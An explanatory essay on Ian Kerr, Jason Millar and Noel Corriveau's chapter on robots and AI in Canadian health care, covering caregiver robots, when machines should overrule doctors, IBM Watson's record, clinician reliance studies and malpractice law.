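# Ian Kerr, Jason Millar and Noel Corriveau on robots and AI in health care

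## The chapter and the machines it describes

*Robots and Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2017) is a chapter by Ian Kerr, Jason Millar and Noel Corriveau in the fifth edition of *Canadian Health Law and Policy*, a textbook published by LexisNexis Canada. In 13 pages, the authors survey medical robots and artificial intelligence (AI) and ask when a machine should take over a task from a person and who should be legally responsible when a patient is harmed.

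Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who died in 2019, held a Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology and cross-appointments in medicine and philosophy. He had addressed the theme in a 2016 Montreal talk, *Robots and their Human Counterparts*, on what medical regulators would face if machines outperformed people at surgery, diagnosis and treatment. Millar, according to Policy Options, holds the Canada Research Chair in the Ethical Engineering of Robotics and AI at the same university. He and Kerr had earlier written *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, a chapter about robots as experts rather than tools. The abstract lists no affiliation for Corriveau.

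LexisNexis Canada's catalogue entry for *Canadian Health Law and Policy, 5th Edition* lists the intended readers as students of law, medicine and nursing, policymakers, malpractice and privacy lawyers, and the people who run hospitals. Robots were a new topic for the book, and medical negligence has its own chapter two places later. Freeland (2017), in *Canadian Health Law and Policy, Fifth Edition*, reported that the editors wanted short chapters that teachers could pair with other material. That helps explain why Kerr and his co-authors raise more questions than they could settle in the space. Their stated goal was "to provoke, challenge and inspire readers to think critically".

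Part one of the chapter describes the technologies. Part two covers "sociotechnical" considerations, meaning how machines change medical work and the people who do it. These include how patients and staff respond to robots socially, and the evidence-based paradox, in which good results justify relying on a machine whose individual decisions nobody can explain. Part three deals with liability for robots and AI themselves, for physicians, and for the institutions that use them. This account is based on the chapter's abstract and on Kerr's longer summary (2019), which gives the overall aim as accessible and efficient care "without over- or under- regulation".

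A Senate committee was studying much the same machines at the time. It held 12 meetings between February and May 2017 and reported that October in the Senate of Canada's *Challenge Ahead* (2017). Its 14 recommendations centre on a national conference and on expert working groups for matters such as ethics, commercialization, jobs and regulatory oversight. None of them covers who compensates a patient injured by a machine, which is the subject of the last third of the chapter by Kerr and his colleagues. The committee's evidence is still the best set of Canadian examples from that year, though many of the witnesses had built or funded the machines they described.

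### Who or what makes the decisions

Under the committee's working definition, robots combine information input with physical action, and AI may or may not make the decisions. For liability, whether AI decides matters more than what the machine looks like. A surgeon who moves an instrument badly has made a familiar kind of mistake, but if software chose the movement, a court has to look elsewhere for the fault.

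The chapter lists surgical robots first. In 1985, surgeons used an industrial arm, the PUMA 560, to help guide a biopsy needle into the brain. The Ottawa Hospital acquired a da Vinci system, whose instruments a surgeon moves from a console, in 2011. By the time Blewett's *The Future Is Now* (2018) was published, the hospital's robotic program had completed 2,000 cases.

Garnette Sutherland, a neurosurgeon at the University of Calgary, described a Canadian-designed robot called neuroArm to senators (Senate of Canada, *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology*, 2017). The surgeon directs the robot's arms from a workstation that recreates the sight, sound and touch of the operation. Software can impose no-go zones and warn of excessive force, and it records the forces of dissection. Sutherland offered the recordings as an aid to training and documentation,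 but they would also be useful evidence in a malpractice trial.

So a person decides, within limits that a program sets, and this is still the usual arrangement. Surgical robots are now common in many medical centres, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Human Health and Equity in an Age of Robotics and Intelligent Machines*, and the ones in routine use follow a surgeon's commands. Sutherland thought automation was inevitable and that robots would be trained to target abnormal tissue by themselves. According to the senators' report, fully autonomous robot surgeons were much further off.

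The user is normally in control of exoskeletons (powered frames that a person wears) and prosthetics. The closest example in the Senate evidence is JACO, a robotic arm that the Quebec company Kinova attaches to electric wheelchairs. Users steer the arm with whatever already controls the chair, whether that is a joystick, a chin or eye controller, a sip-and-puff tube or a brain-to-computer interface. If the arm knocks over a kettle, no clinician is present, so attention shifts to the design of the device and the instructions that came with it.

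Artificial organs use software to make some treatment decisions. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, told the committee about an artificial pancreas under development in Montreal. It calculates insulin doses from real-time blood sugar readings, food intake, activity and the patient's physiology. A physician still decides whether a patient should have such a device.

Pharmacy and hospital automation is easier to reason about, for now. At Humber River Hospital in Toronto, which opened in October 2015, some robots package medications into doses, others deliver them, and others manage supplies. A machine that follows fixed rules can do these repetitive jobs because they have a right answer, and whoever prescribed the drug has already made the clinical choice. The hospital's president, Barbara Collins, credited the digitized hospital with a 20% rise in patient satisfaction,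 fewer medication errors and shorter stays. The hospital reported these results itself, and they cover its whole move to digital systems, so they don't show how much the robots contributed.

Social robots are the hardest to judge by appearance. Nunez (2019) reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, Robots and a Regulatory Gap in Canada* that Humber River became the first Canadian hospital to adopt Pepper, a humanoid robot that greets visitors and gives directions, in 2018. Rosie, which serves the First Nations community of Pelican Narrows in Saskatchewan, also rolls up to a patient and talks, but it is a telepresence robot. A remote physician drives it, speaks through it and makes every medical judgement.

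Goldie Nejat's laboratory at the University of Toronto builds robots, including one called Tangy, that run bingo games and prompt people with dementia through dressing or eating without touching them. The robots use AI to detect when someone is struggling and to adapt, so a system that learns partly decides how to treat that person on a given day.

The last item, Big Data analytics, has no physical body. In March 2017, Kerr explained to a caucus of Liberal senators how such systems differ from ordinary programs, and the University of Ottawa (2017) published his speaking notes. His example was IBM's Watson, which used machine learning to find patterns in data instead of following rules written in advance. Human experts trained it on question-and-answer pairs, tested it, and put it into service once they judged it proficient, after which it was periodically retrained. Kerr thought it was more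 like a medical resident than a tool, and stressed that its designers could not foresee everything it would do.

Ryan Calo, an American legal scholar, calls this property "emergence" in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He prefers the word to "autonomy", which suggests that a robot has intentions. Emergence makes fault harder to establish, because fault often depends on what a defendant could have foreseen, and people build these systems because they find solutions that nobody foresaw. This problem arises with a diagnostic system that keeps learning, even though it never touches the patient, but hardly arises with a da Vinci surgical robot.

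### Social valence

People tend to respond to robots, unlike scalpels, as if they were social beings. Kerr, Millar and Corriveau call this tendency social valence, and it is one of the two issues they single out in part two. Calo had used the term two years earlier, drawing on a large psychological literature. In early experiments, people attributed social roles even to shapes moving about on a page. Later work found that such responses persist over time and in people who know the technology well. The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues found that people do not think a humanlike robot is alive, but do attribute mental states to it and hesitate to cause it discomfort. Calo notes, however, that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers the effect overrated.

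The effect has practical uses in hospitals. Carnegie Mellon University reportedly redesigned a nursing robot called Pearl to look more human so that patients would follow its advice to exercise and take their pills. It may also matter in lawsuits. How often and how well a doctor talks with a patient reportedly has a strong influence on whether the patient sues, and Calo expects hospitals to wonder whether patients should meet the surgical robot beforehand. He suggests that a manufacturer might bargain for a rule that staff give the robot no name or gender, so that an injured patient is less inclined to blame the machine and its maker. In one Stanford study, people operating a robot put more of the blame for failure on it when it looked more human.

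In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Balkin replied to Calo that the substitution of robots for people is unstable and often opportunistic, because people treat the same machine as a person for some purposes and as an object for others. If he is right, a patient may confide in a care robot and later regard it as a faulty appliance, and lawyers will argue for whichever description helps their client.

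### Replacing caregivers

Social valence makes robot caregivers both possible and troubling. In their abstract, Kerr, Millar and Corriveau ask, "when is it appropriate to substitute machines for caregivers?"

The best-known negative answer is *In the hands of machines* by Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), a philosopher and an aged-care consultant in Australia. They observe that people who provide physical care usually provide company too. The person who washes, feeds or cleans for a frail old man may be the only one he talks to all day, and older Australians living alone spent over 79% of their waking time in isolation. Having a robot do the cleaning instead therefore deprives him of that conversation.

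Could the robot not free the staff to talk more? Sparrow and Sparrow accept that this is possible, and that robots which lift patients or carry trays would be welcome if no staff hours disappeared. They don't believe it will happen. Staffing made up 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and managers under that pressure will cut. (They also doubt that robots can undercut badly paid human carers. The two claims are compatible, but only just: a robot cheap enough to be worth buying is cheap enough to replace somebody.)

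They also object that, even if robots cost nothing, offering one as a friend is akin to deception, because a robot companion comforts people only insofar as they take it for something it is not. They add that when a cleaner moves a chair because a resident asked, another human being gives weight to the resident's wishes, which a robot moving the chair would not do.

Nejat argued for robots before the Senate committee. More people need care, and hospitals and care homes are already short of workers. Dementia alone cost Canadians $10.4 billion a year. She cited a US Department of Veterans Affairs analysis in which robot-guided physical therapy cut health care costs by 33% in nine months, though that figure concerns rehabilitation, not companionship. She expected large numbers of assistive robots in private homes within 5 to 10 years, or by 2027 at the latest, at prices of $5,000 or less.

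Recent evidence modestly favours the robots. Kropf (2025), in *Mental Health, AI-based Care Robots and Fair Access to Healthcare*, reviews studies in which socially assistive robots improved mental health and emotional well-being and reduced loneliness compared with ordinary care, including work in care settings in England and Japan. Kropf does not report the size of these effects. Most of the studies were short, so nobody knows how much of the benefit lasts after the novelty wears off.

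Researchers at the University of Victoria produced two scoping reviews (surveys of existing research) in 2025, on the Pepper and NAO robots. *Empathic robots reshape patient care and support* (2026), in the trade publication ICT&Health, describes the group's current work on robots that express or evoke empathy, and presents them as a possible complement to an overstretched workforce. Sparrow and Sparrow would allow robots in that supplementary role, provided employers kept them to it.

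Sparrow (2015), the philosopher of the pair, argues in *Robots in aged care* that the objective elements of a person's welfare matter as well as happiness, and that a future in which robots do all the caring would be a dystopia even if the residents were content. Better scores on well-being measures, such as a loneliness questionnaire, would therefore not answer this objection.

Sparrow and Sparrow proposed a test, asking older people themselves, but the answers conflict. An overview from McMaster University, cited in The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis*, found that older adults worried about losing human contact. They preferred a robot that could interact like a real person, yet perceived the relationship as counterfeit. Nejat, who was testing her own robots, reported that fears eased once care home residents met them, and that users repeatedly rated the social features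 as the most important. Both findings may be true, since a person can enjoy a robot's company and still object to getting it in place of a nurse.

### The legal terms

A Canadian patient injured by poor care will usually sue in negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the injury by doing so. The standard for a physician is that of a reasonable physician in the same position, and Kerr, Millar and Corriveau expect it to evolve as machines improve. They ask whether a physician could be negligent for trusting their own judgement over a machine's recommendation.

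Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. Employers, including hospitals, are typically liable when employees are negligent in the course of their work, as McCague Borlack's *Primer on Vicarious Liability in Canada* explains. If a nurse on staff carelessly gives the wrong dose, the hospital can owe damages even though its managers did nothing wrong. But the rule requires a wrongdoer, and a dispensing robot that makes the same error is not, in law, a person who can be careless. This is why Kerr, Millar and Corriveau ask whether a robot could count as an employee. A hospital also owes some duties directly to patients, and Kerr's summary includes among them the duty to instruct and supervise where robots are concerned.

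## When a machine should overrule a human expert

The 2017 chapter's questions about delegation go back to an argument that Millar and Kerr presented in 2012 at the first We Robot conference and published in 2016. They argued that if engineers built machines that beat human experts at some task, people would find it hard to justify keeping the humans in charge of it. The choice is difficult when a doctor and a machine disagree and nobody has time to find out why.

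### From tool to expert

Millar and Kerr also used IBM's Watson as their example. In 2011 it had beaten Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon installed it in American hospitals. They cite an estimate that the medical literature was doubling every five years, too fast for any physician to keep up.

Kerr, Millar and Corriveau were most interested in Watson's unpredictability. Its designers could not foresee everything it would do, a point Kerr later stressed to the Liberal senators. A robot that welds car bodies works well if it is predictable. Watson drew on a mass of text that kept changing, so someone could understand every line of its code and still not know how it would answer.

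Millar and Kerr compare this gap between rules and performance with human skill. The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who tried to repeat one another's experiments and found that published methods, and even laboratory notes, were usually not enough. The scientists had to work beside someone who had done the experiment. In doing so they picked up tacit knowledge, which is knowing how to do something without being able to explain the rules. Millar and Kerr see a weak form of it in Watson, which human experts had corrected much as a mentor corrects a student, but they don't attribute understanding or intentions to the machine.

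Kerr, Millar and Corriveau call a robot an expert when strong evidence shows that it reliably does a clearly defined job that used to require a human expert, and that its average results are better than the typical expert's. That definition alone would include a paper checklist that outperformed physicians. They would call such a predictable system a sophisticated tool, so unpredictability is in effect a second condition. Unpredictability has more bearing on who is responsible for the machine's mistakes than on how well it performs.

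Human experts can explain themselves, but Millar and Kerr argue that a doctor's explanations are examples of expertise, not the test of it. Watson's display on television of its three best answers, with its confidence in each, was even a crude form of explanation.

### The pull of evidence

In evidence-based medicine, clinicians should choose the option most likely to work according to the best evidence. A pharmacist, for example, recommends acetaminophen for a high fever because it works better than the alternatives. If a machine has a better track record than doctors, the same reasoning favours letting it decide. Millar and Kerr call this pressure the normative pull of evidence.

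The argument for delegation is weak because it relies almost entirely on outside research. Under the standard definition of evidence-based medicine, which Kerr, Millar and Corriveau quote, clinicians should combine the best outside research with their individual expertise. Comparing track records does measure that expertise and may show it to be inferior, but only on average, and clinicians are supposed to notice when a patient is not average.

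Kerr, Millar and Corriveau then consider four cases. If doctor and machine agree and are right, there is nothing to discuss. If they agree and are wrong, the doctor is at least as much to blame as the machine. If the machine is right and the doctor is wrong, a doctor who followed the machine can point to its record, but one who overruled it has no comparable defence.

In the remaining case, the machine is wrong and the doctor saves the patient by overruling it. Millar and Kerr reject this as a reason to let doctors overrule expert robots. They call it "moral luck", a term from the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams for judging people by results they did not control. Before the outcome is known, this disagreement looks exactly like one in which the doctor is mistaken, because her reasons would seem good to her in either case.

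Kerr, Millar and Corriveau accept that people may override a machine that malfunctions, and that early systems may need a human fail-safe. Some errors are plain, as when Watson answered "Toronto" to a *Jeopardy!* clue about a US city. But when two experts disagree, each tends to think the evidence is clearly on their own side, so permission to override "clear" errors does little to settle whose judgment should prevail.

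The argument ends in the evidence-based paradox, in which a hospital adopts a machine out of respect for evidence but may be unable to defend its individual decisions with evidence. If a patient is harmed after a physician's diagnosis, other experts can testify about how she reached it and whether her reasoning was sound. If the hospital followed the machine instead, nobody may be able to reconstruct the reasoning, and the hospital can only cite the machine's past results.

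Doctors accept something similar with drugs, which they prescribe based on trials even when the mechanism is unclear. But every patient in a drug trial gets the same compound, whereas a diagnostic system makes a new judgement for each patient, so the paradox is more than a complaint about black boxes.

Millar and Kerr do not settle when a machine should overrule a human expert. They are wary of requiring machines to explain their decisions, because that might keep useful machines out of hospitals. One of them (they don't say which) is "deeply sympathetic" to television doctors who trust their intuition. Both concede that this sympathy counts for little if the robot is right in nine cases out of ten and the human in seven.

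### What became of Watson

Watson never qualified as an expert robot in medicine. A STAT investigation, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the treatment advice in Watson for Oncology came from a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who told the system which treatments they preferred for which patients. The system searched the literature for articles supporting its recommendations but did not base the recommendations on those articles, and its training did not account for whether patients lived or died.

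Most of the research on the product measured how often it agreed with local oncologists. Agreement was about 33% in an unpublished Danish study and as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the product was as good as those oncologists. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it.

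In 2018, STAT obtained internal IBM slides describing unsafe and incorrect cancer treatment recommendations by Watson. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the slides largely attributed these errors to training on a small number of "synthetic" cases. Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed and that IBM disputed the account, saying 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products.

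IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell its health data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners (AIwire, *IBM Sells Watson Health Assets to Francisco Partners*, 2022). The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, and the deal excluded the core Watson technology (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). Francisco Partners renamed the business Merative that summer (Imaging Technology News, 2022).

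Kerr (2018), in *AIs as Substitute Decision Makers*, wrote of Watson's "overhyped claims and recent stumbles", but maintained that other machine learning systems had already outperformed doctors at a narrow range of tasks or soon would. He could consistently say this because the 2016 argument is conditional, and Watson only failed to meet the condition. The episode still poses a problem for the argument, because a machine's reputation can persuade hospitals to rely on it much as evidence would. Hospitals bought Watson before anyone had shown that it improved care, and those with fewer specialists relied on it most.

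### Nine against seven

Whether a successful override is luck depends on what the doctor can know at the time. An example using the figures of nine and seven helps show how much this matters. Only those two numbers come from Millar and Kerr, and the rest of the example is invented for illustration.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, the doctor and the machine are both right about 65, only the machine is right about 25, only the doctor is right about 5, and neither is right about the other 5.

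| Who decides | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always the doctor | 70 |
| Always the machine | 90 |
| The machine, but the doctor overrides in 6 disagreements chosen at random | 86 on average |
| The machine, but the doctor overrides in 6 disagreements and is right in 4, the machine in 2 | 92 |
| A perfect choice between the two | 95 |

In the 30 cases where only the doctor or only the machine is right, the doctor is right in just five, so overriding the machine at random would harm patients. She improves on the machine only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. If she overrides it in six of the 30 cases and is right in four, she does better than the machine alone, even though she accepts its answer in the other 24.

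An expert who overrides the machine is relying on luck, then, only if nothing distinguishes the cases where she is right. Sometimes there is an obvious difference. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe software that might send a patient home for physiotherapy even though he cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. A clinician who keeps him in hospital because she knows about the stairs is not relying on luck.

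*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the relevant question is often whether human judgement can improve the best available algorithm, not who does better on average. A companion paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), gives an example from chest X-rays. Radiologists did not consistently beat the algorithms overall, but they did better than every algorithm tested in a group making up 29.6% of the sample. The algorithms all called every patient in that group positive, while the radiologists correctly cleared a sizable fraction of them. So it can be possible to identify cases where a doctor's judgement helps, even when the doctor has no information beyond the image. But researchers found this group by statistical analysis, and a radiologist at work may not know when a patient belongs to it.

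### Can clinicians tell?

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to each classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, then showed them advice from an AI and let them revise their answers. The AI was right about 19 of the 24 lesions. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. If they had copied the AI's advice every time, they would have scored 79%.

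The published counts allow a direct test of the luck argument. In 1,953 classifications, either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The dermatologists kept their first answer in 89% of these, and 28% of the answers they kept were right. Their first answer was right in 29% of all 1,953, so they did no better than chance at choosing when to keep it. On a finer measure, how far they moved a slider, they did lean slightly more towards correct advice. The test was hard on them because the experimenters chose the AI's errors at random, without regard to difficulty, and counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong.

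Radiologists have similar trouble. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, but contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of what they already knew. Unless these errors can be corrected, it is best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Their August 2026 version reports the same findings. These findings support handing some decisions entirely to machines, as Millar and Kerr proposed, and leaving others entirely to people.

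Evidence from hospital records is more favorable to the doctors. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a health system that introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's finding of a clot. In 65% of those follow-ups both radiologist and AI found no clot, and in 31% both found one. Judged by these scans, the radiologists met the standard of being right more than half the time when they overruled the AI. The scans are not fully conclusive, though, because a clot can appear or dissolve in a month, and only 3.8% of all patients came back for another scan.

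A much smaller study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), also found that physicians had some skill at filtering AI advice. Nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time unaided and 70.0% after they saw AI recommendations. They often accepted only part of the advice, and one rejected a suggestion to start a thyroid drug before confirmatory testing. The study did not measure whether patients got better.

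These results support about half of Millar and Kerr's argument. A doctor's feeling that she is right is poor grounds for overruling a better machine. But Millar and Kerr also hold that only analysis after the event can separate good overrides from bad ones, and they draw too strong a conclusion from this. Enough of this analysis provides evidence for later cases. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes collecting that evidence. Clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, and each override could help train the system if it were matched with what later happened to the patient. A hospital could then let doctors overrule the machine in the kinds of case where doctors have tended to be right.

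### Doctors who stop deciding

By 2018 Kerr was more worried that doctors would stop overruling machines than that they would overrule them. His essay starts with patients who have lost the capacity to make decisions, and for whom someone else traditionally decides. Health providers increasingly prefer supported decision-making, in which helpers advise and the patient still decides. Kerr thought doctors were moving in the opposite direction, from using software to support their decisions to letting it decide for them.

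He borrowed Balkin's term "substitution effect" for people's habit of treating a machine as a person for some purposes but not others. An AI that reads scans substitutes for a doctor in only one capacity.

Kerr feared an "agentic shift", a concept from Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience experiments. People who act on an authority's instructions may stop seeing themselves as responsible for the result. Kerr had felt something like it while driving in France with GPS. He followed the directions even when he was fairly sure they were wrong. He vowed to give up the device when he got home, but kept using it. He also feared an opposite "autonomous shift", in which people used to following a machine begin to treat it as an authority in its own right.

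*AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers*, the 2019 version Kerr wrote with his Ottawa colleague Vanessa Gruben, concludes that developers should ensure diagnostic tools "remain our supports, not our substitutes". This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 chapter. Kerr and Gruben object to doctors following a recommendation "simply by virtue of its prior statistical success", but the 2016 chapter based an expert robot's claim to decide on such success.

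Kerr and Gruben rest part of their case on the "dignity of risk", the idea from disability rights that people are entitled to make their own choices, including unwise ones. The idea transfers badly to physicians, because the risks they take fall on their patients. Kerr and Gruben are more persuasive when they argue that medicine has advanced through doctors' willingness to take risks, and that doctors who rarely diagnose may lose the skill. The worry about lost skill is as old as the expert-robots paper. Blackman's notes on the 2012 conference, *Dr. Watson?* (2012), record a question about it from the law professor Michael Froomkin, along with a warning about a robot "monoculture" whose consistent errors would be hard to erase.

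Some experiments suggest that doctors do defer to machines in this way. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, and the physicians saw each result. They still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated it as more effective in the first group. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice.

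In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

The dermatologists did the reverse and ignored good advice. A systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much. The two groups may have differed partly because the dermatologists committed themselves to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the physicians in the drug experiment saw the label first and had nothing else to go on. If so, asking doctors to record their own view first would protect them from deference but make them stubborn.

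An agentic shift should also grow with use. In the lung-clot study, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot say whether the radiologists had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking it. Among the most sceptical radiologists, at the 95th percentile, the rejection rate fell from around 65% to 30% by the second year but was back to about 50% by the fifth, which is hard to reconcile with a steady increase in obedience.

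This evidence concerns what clinicians do, but the hypothesis is also about what they feel, and there is little evidence for that part. Janhonen and colleagues review research on automation complacency, in which people assume a system is working properly and stop watching for errors. In one 2023 experiment they describe, nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were associated with its misleading influence, yet the clinicians interviewed denied having been misled. People who think they made up their own minds have not knowingly handed responsibility to the machine. Fatigue, time pressure and workload could produce the same behaviour without any agentic shift.

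Janhonen and colleagues also offer a practical test of whether software supports a clinician's decision or replaces it. If no clinician could assess the basis of a recommendation in the time available, the software is making the decision. An oncologist choosing a treatment over several days may have enough time, and could then follow Kerr and Gruben's advice. In the emergencies Millar and Kerr had in mind, clinicians would not have enough time, so the hospital would have to decide beforehand whether the clinician's or the software's answer prevails.

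## Physicians and the standard of care

If the hospital has set no rule, the physician has to choose between her own judgement and the machine's, and an injured patient may sue her for choosing badly. Kerr, Millar and Corriveau ask whether she was negligent if she trusted her own judgement. In Canada, the answer depends at least as much on what other physicians do as on whether she or the machine is more accurate.

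### The Canadian test

The leading case is *ter Neuzen v. Korn*, a suit against a gynaecologist that the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1995. In excerpts published by the legal research company Alexi, Justice Sopinka wrote that a physician must practise as a prudent and diligent doctor would in the same circumstances. A specialist must show the skill of an average specialist in the field.

Under this test, a court will generally not find a doctor negligent for following "a recognized and respectable practice of the profession", because judges and juries rarely have the expertise to tell a whole profession that it is wrong. Courts make an exception for practices that leave out obvious precautions. According to the passage in Alexi's *Is a standard medical practice negligent in a medical malpractice case?*, the precautions must be "readily apparent to the ordinary finder of fact", meaning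 a judge or juror without medical training. The exception does not cover highly technical questions.

In *ter Neuzen v. Korn and the Standard of Care*, Caulfield (1996) read the decision as re-emphasizing the protection that custom gives doctors. According to BLG's *Supreme Court leaves the standard of care in medical negligence untouched* (2021), the Supreme Court did not take up the test again until January 2021, when it left the test unchanged.

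### Ninety against fifty

In his notes for the Liberal senators, Kerr (2017) imagined a patient with suspected leukemia. The case is unusual, so the physician has consulted Watson, but she disagrees with its diagnosis. Kerr said that in cases like this one, Watson is right 90% of the time and the physician 50%. He gave no source for these rates, and Watson's record in hospitals never matched them, but any system that accurate would raise the same problem. Following Watson feels wrong to the physician, and she compares herself to Abraham, whom God told to sacrifice his child. Her hospital is pressing her to follow Watson because it fears a lawsuit if her gut is wrong.

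If the physician and Watson make mistakes independently, then in 100 such cases Watson alone would be right in 45 and the physician alone in 5. So when only one of them is right, the odds are nine to one that it is Watson.

A Canadian court would start from professional practice. Suppose a physician overrules Watson and the patient dies of the leukemia that Watson had correctly identified. The court would ask whether a prudent specialist could have reached her diagnosis, what tests she ordered, and whether the disagreement should have made her check her own work. In 2017, deferring to software was not the accepted way to diagnose leukemia, so professional custom would have supported a physician who had done that work carefully. A physician who relied only on a gut feeling would have been in trouble even if Watson had not been consulted.

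If the physician follows Watson and it is wrong, the court would ask why she departed from the ordinary method. Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina (2020) work through a similar invented case in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Dr. Knapp finds a four-millimetre nodule in the lung of Ms. Lafrance, who is 70. The accepted protocol, also invented, is to scan the nodule every three months until it reaches ten millimetres. To save money, Dr. Knapp relies on a new AI tool that looks for mutations linked to cancer, and he tells her she does not have cancer. Six months later the nodule measures fifteen millimetres and is malignant.

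Kerr, Millar and Corriveau think Dr. Knapp was arguably negligent because he left the diagnosis to the software, when he should have treated its output like advice from a colleague. They compare him to a pharmacist who relies on software to flag dangerous drug combinations and never reads the patient's file. Such pharmacists have long been liable under Quebec law.

Whichever choice the physician made, the patient must also prove that a correct diagnosis would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In a cancer case, the patient may have to show that prompt treatment offered a better than even chance of survival. Quebec's civil law describes the physician's duty differently but puts a similar burden on the patient.

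Under the law of 2017, then, following Watson was probably a greater legal risk than not following it, the opposite of what Kerr's hospital feared. That would change if relying on such systems became normal practice. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues say that failing to use AI could then lead to liability, and they conclude that existing Canadian law is sufficient in most cases.

But they chose a fairly easy case. Dr. Knapp ignored a clear protocol to save money, while Kerr's physician must choose between her own considered opinion and that of a machine with a better record. While practice is changing, respectable specialists may support either choice. *Ter Neuzen* would then probably protect her whichever she made, though that would not help the patient.

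### From better machines to fewer doctors

Kerr warned the senators that malpractice law might itself displace doctors. He developed the warning in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 article on American law that he wrote with Michael Froomkin and Joelle Pineau. *Robot Law: Volume II* reprinted it in 2025. The article assumes that a machine learning system will one day be significantly more accurate than physicians at some kind of diagnosis. It also assumes that the system replaces a consulting specialist, such as a radiologist, and that another physician still sees the patient.

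They argue that courts will then require doctors to use it. Their main precedent is a 1932 appeals court ruling that a tugboat, the *T.J. Hooper*, should have carried a working radio to receive storm warnings, although this was not yet general practice. American courts long let doctors defend themselves by showing that they had followed customary practice, but by 2009 almost half the states had moved to a standard of reasonable care. Even before that shift, courts began requiring X-rays for suspected fractures very soon after the technology appeared.

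Diagnostic software could spread faster still, because a clinic can send its scans to a computer elsewhere and needs no expensive equipment of its own. Once the software is the standard, relying on a human diagnostician becomes the risky choice. (Courts can also move too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined this, but the malpractice verdicts continued.)

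Demand for specialists would fall next. At first hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctors. To recover the cost, they would give each remaining doctor more of the machine's diagnoses to check, until she could do little more than catch absurd ones, though she would still be liable for errors she missed. Eventually hospitals and insurers would drop the check. The early evidence was mixed. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of AI was putting many students off radiology, but American radiology programmes had just drawn their highest percentage of applicants since 2010.

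The last stage is diagnostic monoculture, in which one mechanized approach dominates diagnosis and its errors become hard to notice. If only machines diagnose, problems arise when equipment changes. A radiologist can read a sharper scan almost immediately, but a system trained on the old images needs a large set of new images labelled by experts, and by then there may be few experts left.

If machines also choose treatments, they produce the results they later learn from. A system that always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer will never generate data on whether radiation works better. Tumours can take years to show up, so a mistake could last a long time.

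Froomkin and colleagues say that nobody could be confident that accuracy would hold up or keep improving, though they do not claim that it must decline. They also concede that the shortage of labelled scans would matter less if systems learned from fewer examples. The treatment problem is harder to solve, because better software cannot supply the results of a treatment that nobody received. A clinical trial could supply them, but only within the ethical limits on experiments with patients who have deadly diseases.

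### Four ways to change the law

Froomkin and colleagues consider four changes to malpractice law. One is to revive the locality rule, under which American courts compared a doctor only with others in similar communities. A small-town doctor could then work without AI for longer, but hospitals and insurers would still adopt it to save money, and the rule might slow innovation in the rest of medicine. Excusing all doctors who don't use AI has the same weakness, and patients would lose the more accurate diagnosis.

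A narrower exception comes closer to what they want. Doctors would have to consult the system but could overrule it without liability unless they were grossly negligent. They would remain liable for failing to overrule it when they should have. Froomkin and colleagues worry that doctors with this protection would overrule it too often, harming patients whom the machine had diagnosed correctly.

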